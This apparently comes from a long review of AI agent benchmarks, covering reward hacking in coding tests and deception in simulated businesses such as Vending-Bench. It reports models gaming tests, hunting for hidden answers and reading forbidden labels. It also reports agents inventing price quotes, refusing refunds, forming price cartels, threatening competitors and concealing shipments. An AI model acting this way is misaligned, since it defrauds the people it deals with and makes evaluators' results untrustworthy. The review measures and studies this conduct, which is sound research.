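Hacks on even a few per cent of tasks can distort a leaderboard if models solve few tasks. If a model appears to solve 10 out of 100 tasks but hacked 3 of them, 30% of its successes are false. When the GSO team penalised hacks, o3 dropped from second place to sixth and Kimi K2 from fifth to tenth.

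Flaws in a benchmark can also inflate scores. In *KernelBench-Verified*, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 under the standard rules to 0.88 with a faster baseline and hidden tests. On short sequences of operations, the faster baseline alone lowered it from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests lowered it by only another 0.03. Hidden tests mattered more on single operations, where they lowered the average from 1.37 to 1.17. One kernel measured 374 times as fast as PyTorch. It was supposed to replace negative numbers with zero but returned its input unchanged, because the visible inputs contained no negative numbers.

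Screening has also worked in live contests. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, describe a system for three AMD contests in writing GPU kernels, where the evaluator's code is public. It combines three checks:

1. Fixed rules, initially from experts, look for known exploits.
2. A physical limit catches impossible times. If a kernel has to read one gigabyte from memory and the chip can move five terabytes per second, it needs at least 0.2 milliseconds.
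3. A language model searches for new exploits. Its most confident findings become fixed rules, which are cheaper to run.

Hacks made up 3.45% of submissions before the screening (4,889 of 141,800) and 0.37% afterwards (152 of 40,998). This ninefold fall is encouraging, but it comes from an uncontrolled before-and-after comparison over 32 days. Some entrants may have stopped cheating for other reasons, and others may have found exploits that nobody detected. A few entrants with hundreds of submissions each could also account for much of the change.

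### When a shortcut is legitimate

All these rates depend on where researchers draw the line between clever work and cheating, which varies between studies. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents prediction tasks with a planted shortcut that raises the visible score but fails on hidden data. Two language models judged 57.1% of the runs to be reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%.

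In one task, each record comes from a source, which could be a household. The same sources appear in the training data and the visible test, so an agent can predict a source's value by averaging its earlier values. This method fails on the hidden test, which contains only new sources. The judges called 82.5% of runs on this task reward hacking.

Yet an electricity company that wants to forecast next month's consumption for its existing customers should use their past consumption. Doing so is wrong only if the company needs forecasts for new customers, and half of the runs included no warning about such shortcuts. The other half are better evidence of cheating because their instructions explicitly warned against this kind of overlap. The average shortcut rate was still 54.0% with the warning, compared with 60.2% without it. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8% with the warning, but DeepSeek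 V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%.

Prasad and colleagues were more lenient on a task whose labels were coin flips. Agents often read the test labels, which the instructions forbade, but the researchers counted this as hacking only if the final solution used them. Their measure therefore leaves out some clear rule-breaking, and it also counts some methods that would be reasonable elsewhere.

*KernelBench-Verified* allows a kernel that works only for arrays of the tested size but rejects one that works only for the tested values. Specialising for size is a normal optimisation because programmers often know in advance how large their arrays will be, but they rarely know what values the arrays will contain.

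Some of GSO's cases are harder to classify as cheating. GPT-5 sped up the exponential function for 16-bit numbers with a table of all 65,536 possible inputs. Such a table can be a legitimate technique because it covers every case, but the GSO team objected that the agent had replaced the function's public interface instead of improving the function itself. In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked only three positions in a list to decide whether its numbers ran in sequence, so the program returned wrong data for some lists. One can't tell from the code alone whether the model was exploiting a gap in the tests or had made a mistake.

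### How reliable the labels are

Once researchers have chosen a definition of cheating, language models can apply it fairly consistently. The two judges in *BAITBENCH* agreed on 93.6% of cases, with a kappa of 0.87 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was only 0.52 on the coin-flip task, where one judge flagged 11.7% of runs and the other flagged 21.0%. Agreement also shows only that the judges apply the criteria in the same way, not that the definition is sound.

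*EvilGenie* (2025), a test of cheating on programming problems, compared detection methods with human review. A language model judge worked very well in unambiguous cases, and held-out tests added little. Zhao and colleagues cite a harder collection, TRACE, which has 54 categories of exploit. GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of the exploits in it.

Thaman used fixed rules instead of a judge to flag exploits and checked 100 runs by hand. Of the 50 flagged runs, 47 were exploits, and none of the 50 unflagged runs were. With a sample this small, up to about 6% of all unflagged runs could still be exploits. If the rules flag 5% of all runs and 6% of the rest are exploits, the true rate is about 10%, twice the reported rate. Low rates are especially sensitive to this error because nearly all the runs are unflagged.

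### Why the rates have no common scale

Claude Opus 4.5's cheating rate could be 0% in one study and 84% in another because the studies counted different things. Thaman looked for forbidden actions in the logs, while the Weco study looked for kernels whose visible gains didn't carry over to training.

| Study | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| METR, o3 | Cheating confirmed by a person | 0.7% on HCAST, at least 30% on RE-Bench |
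| *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* | Visible gain without a hidden gain | 73.8% on kernels, 46.8% on contest problems |
| Atinafu and Cohen | Any edit to the evaluator | About 50% |
| Thaman | Exploit found by fixed rules | 0% to 13.9% |
| GSO's audit | Finished code that GPT-5 flags | 30% on average |
| Prasad and colleagues | Final solution that language models flag | 20.8% to 76.1% |
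| Baslak and colleagues | Detected hack, per contest submission | 3.45% before screening |

The reported rate of cheating can vary widely with the definition alone. In an invented example, an agent makes 100 runs. In 30 of them it searches for hidden answers, and in 8 of those it finds some and uses them. In another 25 runs it works honestly, but its gains don't carry over to the hidden cases. A researcher who counts attempts would report a rate of 30%, while one who counts dishonest solutions would report 8%. One who compares visible and hidden scores would count both the 8 and the 25 and report 33%, if the copied answers don't help on the hidden cases.

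The cheating rate also depends on whether a study counts submissions or runs. If an agent sends 200 submissions in a contest and one is a hack, the rate is 0.5% per submission but 100% per run. The studies used different tasks, instructions and harnesses, all of which can affect how often agents cheat. Comparing rates within one study, such as before and after locking the evaluator, avoids most of these problems.

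Few rates are available for the newest models, and none of these studies covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, which now lead on some of the contest problems. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, November 2026) found that nearly all of the recent models tested, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, looked for hidden answers on at least some of 20 difficult software tasks. But Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke this behaviour and counted attempts to find the answers, so the result can't serve as a rate for ordinary work. It does suggest that the behaviour has persisted through several generations of models since o3.

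In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours when it counted as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of what the model can do.

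## Simulated businesses run by one agent

In a simulated business, the agent can't replace a bad attempt with a better one, and money it spends on the wrong stock in January is still gone in December. The final score depends on hundreds or thousands of decisions about suppliers, prices and customers, most of which require no programming.

### A year with one vending machine

In Vending-Bench 2, the agent receives $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco. It has one simulated year to make as much money as it can, and its work follows a cycle:

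1. It searches the internet for wholesalers and emails them. Other language models play the suppliers and write the replies.
2. It bargains over the price and pays for an order, which later arrives at a storage facility.
3. It moves the goods to the machine and sets the selling prices.
4. Simulated customers buy. How much they buy depends on the price, the day of the week, the season and the weather.
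5. Card payments reach the agent's account within a day, but the agent has to collect cash from the machine.

The location costs $2 a day, and Andon Labs ends the run early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or change the terms after a deal, and even honest ones try to get as much as they can. Deliveries can arrive late, suppliers can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, so unsold stock adds nothing, and an agent can gain by lying to suppliers or refusing refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

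The first version of *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether agents could keep doing a simple job for a long time. Every model had runs that derailed. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its goods as delivered before they had arrived, failed to stock the machine and declared the business closed. When it kept being charged the $2 fee, it tried to contact the FBI. The same model still had the highest average net worth, $2,218, compared with $844 for one person who worked for five hours with no preparation. These failures had no clear connection to when the model's context (the text it can take in at once) filled up, so a lack of memory doesn't seem to explain them.

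### The leaderboard and the $63,000 estimate

The table combines the top of the public leaderboard in late September 2026 with Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which added three models that month.

| Model | Average final balance | Margin on the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
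| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | – |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | ± $1,604 |

Newer models don't always earn more. Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than two of its predecessors did, and in November Claude Fable 5.2 placed 12th, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026).

GPT-6 Astra's balance is about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs considers achievable with a good strategy. The company based its estimate on the most profitable product that models had found in early runs, a family-size bag of Doritos. It assumed that a good player could bargain suppliers down to half price and work out the best way to stock the machine from the first 60 days of sales. This gives a profit of $206 a day for 302 days, or $62,212, and the initial $500 brings the total close to $63,000.

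Epoch AI treats the estimate as the performance of a skilled human, but no person earned the money. Andon Labs calls the assumption about half price conservative because people often talk the AI agents that run its real vending machines into giving them things for free. That comparison suits the simulated suppliers, which are also language models, but it is little evidence about human wholesalers.

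The score has no upper limit. Andon Labs notes that a perfect player could stock far more valuable goods and persuade the suppliers to give them away. The suppliers are chatbots, so some of the possible gains in score would come from manipulating them, which few people would call business skill.

### Agents against people and simple programs

A better way to judge the scores is to let people run the same simulation. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) did this with an online shop based on data from 1688, a Chinese wholesale marketplace. The operator starts with 2,000 yuan in cash and a 1,000-yuan deposit, and can list up to 50 of 98,843 real products. The shop holds no stock. It pays a supplier as soon as a customer orders, but receives the customer's money only some days after delivery, so it can run out of cash even when sales are good. Refunds, late deliveries and bad reviews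 can bring fines and lower the shop's rating, and a lower rating reduces demand for all its products.

Agents could act twice a day for 365 days. Their score was net assets, meaning cash, the deposit and money still on its way. Shi and colleagues ran eight models three times in each of two harnesses, ReAct and Hermes. ReAct offers little beyond the shop's own tools, while Hermes adds tools for planning, notes and code.

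| Operator | Final net assets (yuan) | Orders | Profit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, average | 217,610 | 9,442 | 35.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes | 59,460 | 1,929 | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Hermes | 52,930 | 3,251 | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct | 40,890 | 996 | 51.3% |
| Rule-based program | 24,480 | 1,605 | 40.3% |

The best system reached 27.3% of the average for three people, none of whom had run an online shop before. The sample is small, and the people worked through a visual dashboard over five days, but the gap is too wide to dismiss. The rule-based program only removes products that don't sell or have supply problems and replaces them with products from the daily market report, yet it beat six of the 16 combinations of model and harness. The comparable program in CEO-BENCH beat every model.

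People don't outscore agents in every simulation. *EcoGym* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simpler vending business, on freelance work and on running a content platform. On the platform, the agent takes one action a day, such as attracting new users or paying creators, and the score is the average number of daily users. Three human experts averaged 1,404 users, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1,595. In the freelance simulation, where an agent must complete paid tasks without burning out, Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned the least. Gemini 3 Pro came first in both the freelance simulation and the vending business.

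*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) used a program as the yardstick. Agents had $80,000 and 30 simulated days to run a cross-border wholesale shop while dealing with tariffs, permits, buyers' questions and 60 scripted competitors. The score was cash plus a discounted value for stock and money owed to the shop, minus the shop's debts. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, averaging $188,488 over ten runs, and MiniMax M2.5 did worst, averaging $20,856. Just over half of all runs lost money.

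A program designed by experts reached $436,195 in the same market. It used only information that the agents could also get, which shows that much higher profits were possible. But Pan and colleagues built both the program and the market. They knew in advance which kinds of evidence were worth collecting, whereas an agent had to find out within 30 days.

### Buying cheaply and selling more

Andon Labs reports that the strongest models on Vending-Bench 2 use their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices, either by bargaining or by finding better suppliers. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much and once paid $2.40 a can for soda.

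The demand formula helps to explain why the purchase price matters so much. Vending-Bench 2 uses the same sales simulation as the first version, in which a language model, GPT-4o, invented three numbers for each product: a reference price, the usual daily sales at that price, and an elasticity, which determines how strongly sales react to price. Before the adjustments for weather, season and variety, the calculation is roughly

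sales = usual sales × (1 + elasticity × relative difference from the reference price)

Suppose a drink has a reference price of $2, usual sales of 10 a day and an elasticity of −1.5. These figures are invented.

| Purchase price | Selling price | Sold per day | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $2.00 | 10 | $10.00 |
| $1.00 | $2.50 | 6.25 | $9.38 |
| $1.00 | $2.17 (the best price) | 8.7 | $10.21 |
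| $0.50 | $2.00 | 10 | $15.00 |

Here perfect pricing adds only 2% to the profit, while halving the purchase price adds 50%.

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measures bargaining separately from profit. In the simulation, an agent starts with 100,000 yuan and runs up to four online shops for a year. It has to buy its stock from a pool of 576 suppliers, 152 of which are fraudulent. A fixed program decides what each supplier charges and accepts, and a language model only puts those decisions into words, so even an eloquent agent can't talk a supplier below its hidden minimum.

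One supplier, for example, asked 149.81 yuan for an item that shops could sell for about 199.75. The supplier would accept as little as 101.27, so there were 98.48 yuan between its minimum and the resale price to bargain over. An agent that accepted the first offer would get about half of that amount. The 18 models got between 60% and 81% of the available amount on average, but the best bargainers didn't earn the most. The score is the money in the agent's bank and platform accounts at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

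| Model | Final money (yuan) | Share of the bargaining range | Spending that went to fraudulent suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,431,000 | 67% | 18.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 805,000 | 77% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 702,000 | 70% | 16.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 259,000 | 81% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 1,100 | 63% | 20.1% |

Fraud cost GPT-5.6 Sol less than one might expect, because the fraudulent suppliers usually delivered something. Some overcharged, and others sent defective goods or only 60% to 70% of the order. An agent that trades on a large scale can absorb such losses.

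The other shop simulations also rewarded scale. The human participants in *MerchantBench* had lower profit margins than the best agents but handled about five times as many orders as Qwen3.7-Max. In *Business Arena*, the leading models kept reinvesting their revenue and invested 150% to 199% of their starting capital in total, while Qwen3.7-Max invested only 22%. A single vending machine has little room to grow this way, which is probably why buying at low prices matters more on Vending-Bench 2.

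In *E-Commerce Bench*, agents that expanded carelessly went bankrupt. One Qwen3.5-Plus run filled four shops with stock in January, sold too little of it and went bankrupt in May. Two GPT-5.5 runs failed on day 17, before receiving any revenue. The platform holds the money from a sale for nine days, and the agent then has to transfer it to its bank account. On more than a third of the days when an agent's bank account was overdrawn, the agent already had enough money on the platform to cover the overdraft and only needed to transfer it.

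Models also made basic pricing errors. Half the models in *E-Commerce Bench* changed their prices fewer than three times a year on average, despite seasons and promotions. In one *Business Arena* run, MiniMax M2.5 charged the same price for a product in every country, although it had identified differences in transport and tariffs. It sold 98 of 142 orders below cost. The model also paid an average of $51,750 in fines for selling without the required permits.

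### Steady work and memory

Many agents did less as the year went on. Shi and colleagues measured the share of opportunities to act that each operator used, and took the lowest share over any 30 days. It was 100% for the people and between 10.6% and 99.4% for the agents. In one run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that its shop couldn't recover, and then did nothing in 355 of its remaining 523 opportunities to act.

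Staying active wasn't enough to match the people, though. The rule-based program also scored 100% on this measure, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.4% in ReAct with nearly as many tool calls as the people, but both finished far behind. The people were also better than most agents at adjusting what they sold to the season and their budget.

Memory is another weakness. A year of work produces far more text than a model can read at once, so *E-Commerce Bench* deletes the oldest messages and lets the agent keep 20 notes. The models used only 2.1% of their tool calls for these notes. About a third of their searches for products and suppliers repeated an earlier search exactly.

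Fan and colleagues also tested whether agents learned from earlier deals. For repeat orders, they measured how far each price exceeded the lowest one that the agent had already obtained from that supplier for the same item. They then repeated the calculation with the agent's prices in random order. An agent that remembered its best deals should do better than the random order, but only two of the 18 models did, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max-Preview. (Fan and colleagues work with the team that develops Qwen.)

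A better memory system can greatly improve an agent's results. In the vending business of *EcoGym*, a memory of past episodes raised Gemini 3 Pro's average net worth from 11,282 to 18,939. Gemini 3 Flash gained most from a different type of memory, which raised its result from 5,676 to 10,099. No type was best for both models, and one type made Gemini 3 Pro worse at freelance work.

Notes can also preserve mistakes. In a *MerchantBench* run, Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest. It acted on this belief for months, and its range shrank from 47 products to three. Qwen3.7-Max once misremembered the year as ending on day 285. It stopped adding products with 83 days left and resumed when day 285 passed and the simulation continued.

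### Large differences between runs

In *E-Commerce Bench*, Qwen3.7-Max finished one year-long run with 6,290 yuan and another with 358,790. Two runs with identical actions end with the same amount of money, so the difference comes from the model's own choices, apart from some variation in how the suppliers word their messages.

This spread makes close rankings unreliable. GPT-5.5 went bankrupt in two of its five runs and did very well in others. The standard error of its average is about 308,000 yuan, so its 702,000 yuan can't be distinguished from Claude Fable 5's 805,000 or Claude Opus 4.8's 498,000. The top result in *MerchantBench* is similarly uncertain because it comes from three runs of Qwen3.7-Max with a standard deviation of 55% of their average. GPT-5.6 Sol's runs in ReAct varied by only 3%.

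More runs make rankings more reliable. Pan and colleagues split their ten runs per model into two groups of five and found nearly the same ranking in both. But an average doesn't show the risk of failure, which matters to anyone who would trust an agent with money. Only four of the 15 models they tested kept at least their starting capital in every run.

Rankings also change from one simulation to another. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in *Business Arena* but 14th of 18 in *E-Commerce Bench*, where it went bankrupt in two of five runs. Qwen3.7-Max had the best result in *MerchantBench* but placed 13th in *E-Commerce Bench*. GPT-5.6 Sol did well in all three, which is better evidence of general ability than first place in any one.

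### Invented customers and suppliers

The demand formula can determine whether a decision is a mistake. Claude Opus 4.8 was wrong to expect that removing weak products would help the others, because *MerchantBench* calculates demand for each product independently. Similar products do compete in *E-Commerce Bench*, because it limits how much customers will buy in each category.

Suppose two products would each sell 20 units a day if nothing limited demand. In *MerchantBench* the shop sells 40. In *E-Commerce Bench*, with D as the unlimited demand for the whole category and κ as its capacity, a category sells

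κD / (κ + D)

If κ is also 20 and no other limit applies, the two products together sell 13.3 units, or 6.7 each. Removing one raises the other's sales to 10. The belief that ruined Claude's shop in one simulation would have been partly right in the other. We can't tell from either formula which simulation is closer to a real shop.

The content platform in *EcoGym* has the same problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won with 643 items of mediocre quality, while the runner-up produced 326 better ones. The formula rewarded quantity, so the winning strategy worked in the simulation, but real users might have left.

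*MerchantBench* uses a year of actual orders for each product, which makes its seasonal demand realistic. But those records only show what people bought at the prices of the time, so the designers still had to assume how demand would react to a different price or a lower rating. Pan and colleagues tested their market by comparing sensible policies with careless ones and with obvious shortcuts. The sensible policies earned more in all five areas they highlight, including pricing and tariffs. This makes the scores more credible, although an agent might find a shortcut that the designers didn't think of.

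The simulations also supply the customers, so a product in the vending machine sells as soon as its price is reasonable. A new business first has to get people to notice it. Agents devised the real businesses listed on Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, and several of these had made no sales.

An agent may also recognize that its customers are invented. According to 新智元, Claude Fable 5.2 recalled from the original Vending-Bench paper that every product had an elasticity, a reference price and a figure for usual sales. It suspected that a supplier's closure was a trap and that customers' complaints were test questions. It bargained weakly and placed only small orders, which earned it no wholesale discounts. This evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test) makes the model's 12th place hard to interpret, because it might run a real business more boldly if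 its suspicion caused its caution.

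## Deception and price-fixing in the vending simulations

The final balance in Vending-Bench 2 doesn't show how an agent earned it. A dollar the agent saves by comparing suppliers counts the same as a dollar it owes a customer but keeps. Andon Labs therefore also reads the transcripts of its runs, which contain the agents' emails, notes and reasoning. Since February 2026 the company has published accounts of the behavior of many of the leading models, which describe invented price quotes, unpaid refunds and agreements between competitors to keep prices high.

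Each account covers only a few runs. Andon Labs chooses which passages to quote, and it doesn't usually repeat the runs with different instructions to see whether the behaviour changes. The transcripts are therefore good evidence that a model did something, but weak evidence of how often it would do so again or why.

Lies can be hard to identify because models often misremember prices. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context when it wrote the message, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This strict rule excludes cases where a model forgets a price and guesses one in its own favour.

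### Competing machines at one location

Agents can fix prices in Vending-Bench Arena, where several of them run machines at the same location for a year, but not in Vending-Bench 2, where an agent has no competitors. Agents in the Arena can email one another, trade goods and send money. According to AI Engineer's profile of Andon Labs, the rules allow price wars and collaboration, but each agent gets its own score. Customers almost always buy the cheapest option.

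An invented example shows why such a market tempts agents to collude. Two agents buy cola at $1 a can. Every day 20 customers each want one can, will pay up to $2.50 and choose the cheaper machine. If their prices are equal, the agents split the customers evenly.

| Prices | A's daily profit | B's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $2.50 | $15 | $15 |
| A charges $2.40, B charges $2.50 | $28 | $0 |
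| Both charge $1.10 after a price war | $1 | $1 |

If the agents agree to charge $2.50, each earns $14 a day more than in a price war. Their combined gain of $28 a day comes entirely from the customers, whose losses don't appear in any agent's score.

The agreement is also fragile. If A undercuts B, it gains $13 that day. If B responds by keeping its prices low permanently, A loses $14 on every remaining day, so cheating is profitable only on the last day of the year. But if both agents expect the agreement to collapse that day, neither has a reason to keep it the day before, and the same argument applies to every earlier day. Agents that don't reason that far ahead can keep a cartel going for months.

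Scores from the Arena depend on which other agents are competing, so they aren't comparable with the single-agent scores. In September 2026, Andon Labs tested three models in both settings.

| Model | Alone, average of six runs | Arena, average of four games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

All three earned less in the Arena, and Grok and Opus changed places.

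Press reports sometimes confuse the two tests. Claude Opus 5 earned an average of $11,182 operating alone, but TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) gives this as its result in "competitive" operation. The model's cartels in the Arena therefore can't explain the figure.

### Conduct from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8

The table lists the models in the order in which Andon Labs reported on them.

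| Model | Price quotes used in bargaining | Refunds | Price-fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Some invented | Some promised but not paid | Formed a cartel |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Some invented | None paid | Took part |
| GPT-5.5 | Accurate | All paid | Took part in some games |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No deception found | – | Took part, but less often |
| Claude Fable 5 | Some invented | – | Proposed cartels |
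| Claude Opus 5 | Some invented | Almost none paid | In all six Arena games |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Some invented | Refused | Rejected it |
| GPT-6 Sol | Some invented | – | None |
| Grok 4.7 | Some invented | Mostly refused | None |

Opus 4.6 drew attention in February because it combined misconduct with a record score. According to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it averaged $8,017 when operating alone, beating Gemini 3's previous record of $5,478. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* called the model a ruthless but successful capitalist. Readers could reasonably suspect that the ruthlessness explained the success.

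The comparison of Opus 4.7 with GPT-5.5 weakened that suspicion. Both models received hundreds of refund requests for faulty goods. Opus 4.7 paid none of them and GPT-5.5 paid them all, yet GPT-5.5 earned more in the Arena. GPT-5.5 joined some price cartels, but in a later set of games it never accepted an invitation to collude. A few games against one set of opponents are evidently not enough to predict how a model will respond to such offers.

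In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported better conduct and a lower score. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but the company found none of the lying or attempts to control competitors that it had seen in earlier Claude models. This looks like evidence that honesty costs money, but most of the mistakes that Andon Labs lists have little to do with honesty:

- Opus 4.8 sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run it paid over $9,000 for a "membership".
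- It often left its machine mostly empty.
- It priced cola well above its competitors' and kept the price there after sales had stopped, writing about "premium positioning".
- It rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run.

The model did much better at "High" reasoning effort than at "Max". At "Max" it produced about five times as much reasoning text, which filled its context sooner, so the harness shortened the record of earlier events more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that the model lost too much information as a result.

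Bargaining may be an exception. Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and it sometimes invented competing offers. These lies could account for part of the difference, although Opus 4.8 was also worse at tasks where it had no occasion to lie.

Opus 4.8 fixed prices deliberately. In one run it considered whether it might be reported for collusion, since the simulation has a tool for reporting unfair behaviour. It decided that the rules didn't forbid coordination, agreed to the deal and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also threatened a competitor with a price war unless the competitor restored the agreed prices. On other occasions it declined to collude because it thought the rules probably forbade it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had refused on grounds of ethics and integrity.

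### Fable 5 and its cartels

Claude Fable 5 returned to some of the earlier behaviour in June. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it proposed every cartel in five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could control the competitor's prices. It still finished behind both other models.

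Five games is a small sample, so the company ran 24 more of its internal business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, a gap at least this large would appear about 10% of the time, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive evidence of a real difference.

Higher email volume appears to explain only part of why Fable 5 colluded more than Opus 4.8. Fable 5 sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, and the share of its emails that concerned coordination was more than twice as high. Together, these ratios imply that it sent at least roughly 12 times as many emails about coordination.

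Fable 5's reasoning about price-fixing was inconsistent. In one run it called the practice "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes another case, in which the model told a competitor that it would never join a price-fixing agreement. Privately, it planned to match its competitors' higher prices because this would probably maximise everyone's profit.

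Competition law in many countries would treat those two cases differently, even though customers may pay the same price in both. An agreement between competitors to fix prices is generally illegal, but a shop that independently matches a competitor's high price usually breaks no law.

Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when the researchers tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids what others could easily detect rather than what does the most harm. A simpler explanation fits the refusal equally well. Insurance fraud is clearly a crime, so training could easily teach a model to refuse it, whereas there is no sharp line between hard bargaining and lying.

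### Broken truces, refunds and false quotes

In July, Andon Labs put Opus 5 in the Arena with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Opus 5 broke 11 price truces, while one of the other models broke two and the other broke one. Breaking a truce is bad faith towards a competitor, but it also lowers prices, so customers may have benefited. Counting broken truces and cartels together as misconduct would hide this difference.

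Refusing refunds has a clearer victim, at least within the simulation. Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. The refusals are evidence of how Opus 5 behaves, but they explain little of its score. Andon Labs estimates that refusing refunds was worth at most about $424 a run. Even if Opus 5 had gained that full amount in its single-agent runs, it would be less than 4% of the average balance of $11,182.

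False quotes could be worth more, because the purchase price affects every later sale. In September, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda, and the supplier had refused to go down to $1.00. On day 6 of the simulation, Opus 5.5 told a competing supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and the new supplier matched the false figure. If the agent sold ten sodas a day for the rest of the year (an invented figure), saving 35 cents per can would add up to about $1,250, three times the estimate for refunds.

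However, an honest request for $1.00 might have produced the same price, especially from a supplier that is itself a language model. To measure how much the lie saved, researchers would have to replay the negotiation many times with and without the false quote.

In another, more elaborate false quote, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices. It also described a relationship of about three weeks as one of several months. The false prices were all almost the same fraction of the true ones, so an ordinary memory lapse is very unlikely to explain them.

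The same model considered and rejected collusion about 30 times and never took part, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in every one of its Arena games. A new version can therefore improve on collusion and still lie, so a single grade for "business ethics" is not very informative.

GPT-6 Sol was the first OpenAI model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers. It also kept goods it had not been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 told one supplier that another wholesaler charged $2.45 for cola, when the real price was $2.55. In its notes, it made concealing duplicate shipments a standing policy.

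GPT-6 Astra leads the single-agent ranking and, according to Andon Labs, never lied, so an agent can do very well without deception. But the models also differ in skill, so Astra's result doesn't establish that Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol would have earned as much if they had been honest.

### Price collusion in a controlled experiment

Economists have produced one part of this pattern under controlled conditions. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents built on GPT-4 set prices for competing products. The agents couldn't talk to each other, and their instructions didn't mention collusion. In each of 300 periods, an agent went through the same steps:

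1. It read its own past prices, sales and profits, as well as its competitor's past prices.
2. It read the plans and insights that it had written down in the previous period.
3. It updated these notes and chose a new price.

The experiment used a standard economic model of demand, in which a cheaper product attracts more customers but doesn't attract all of them. With typical values, the first seller's sales are

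q₁ = 100 · e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and the 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy nothing. Each unit costs the seller 1. Under this formula, the competitive price is about 1.47, where neither seller can earn more by changing its price alone. Their combined profit is highest when both charge about 1.93. Each seller's profit is roughly 22 at the competitive price and 34 at the higher one. If one seller cuts its price from 1.93 to 1.66 and the other keeps its price at 1.93, the first seller's profit rises to 41 and the other's falls to 20.

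The incentive to undercut is therefore the same as in the vending example, but weaker. The reference prices also let an observer compare an agent's prices with those expected under normal competition. This is harder in the Arena, where an observer can see that an agent raised its prices by 34% but can't easily calculate what the competitive prices would have been.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that the agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level. GPT-4 came close to the most profitable price when it was the only seller, so incompetence doesn't explain the result. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, under the version of the instructions that reminded the agents that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The agents' written plans suggested a concern about starting a price war, and further tests supported the idea that this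 concern helped keep prices high.

The experiment supports the claim that language models can arrive at high prices without any agreement, much as Fable 5 planned to do after publicly refusing one. But it used a much older model and didn't reproduce the emails proposing a cartel, the threats against competitors who lower their prices, or the lies to suppliers. The evidence for that conduct in current models still comes mainly from Andon Labs' reading of its transcripts.

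### Whether the agents were playing a game

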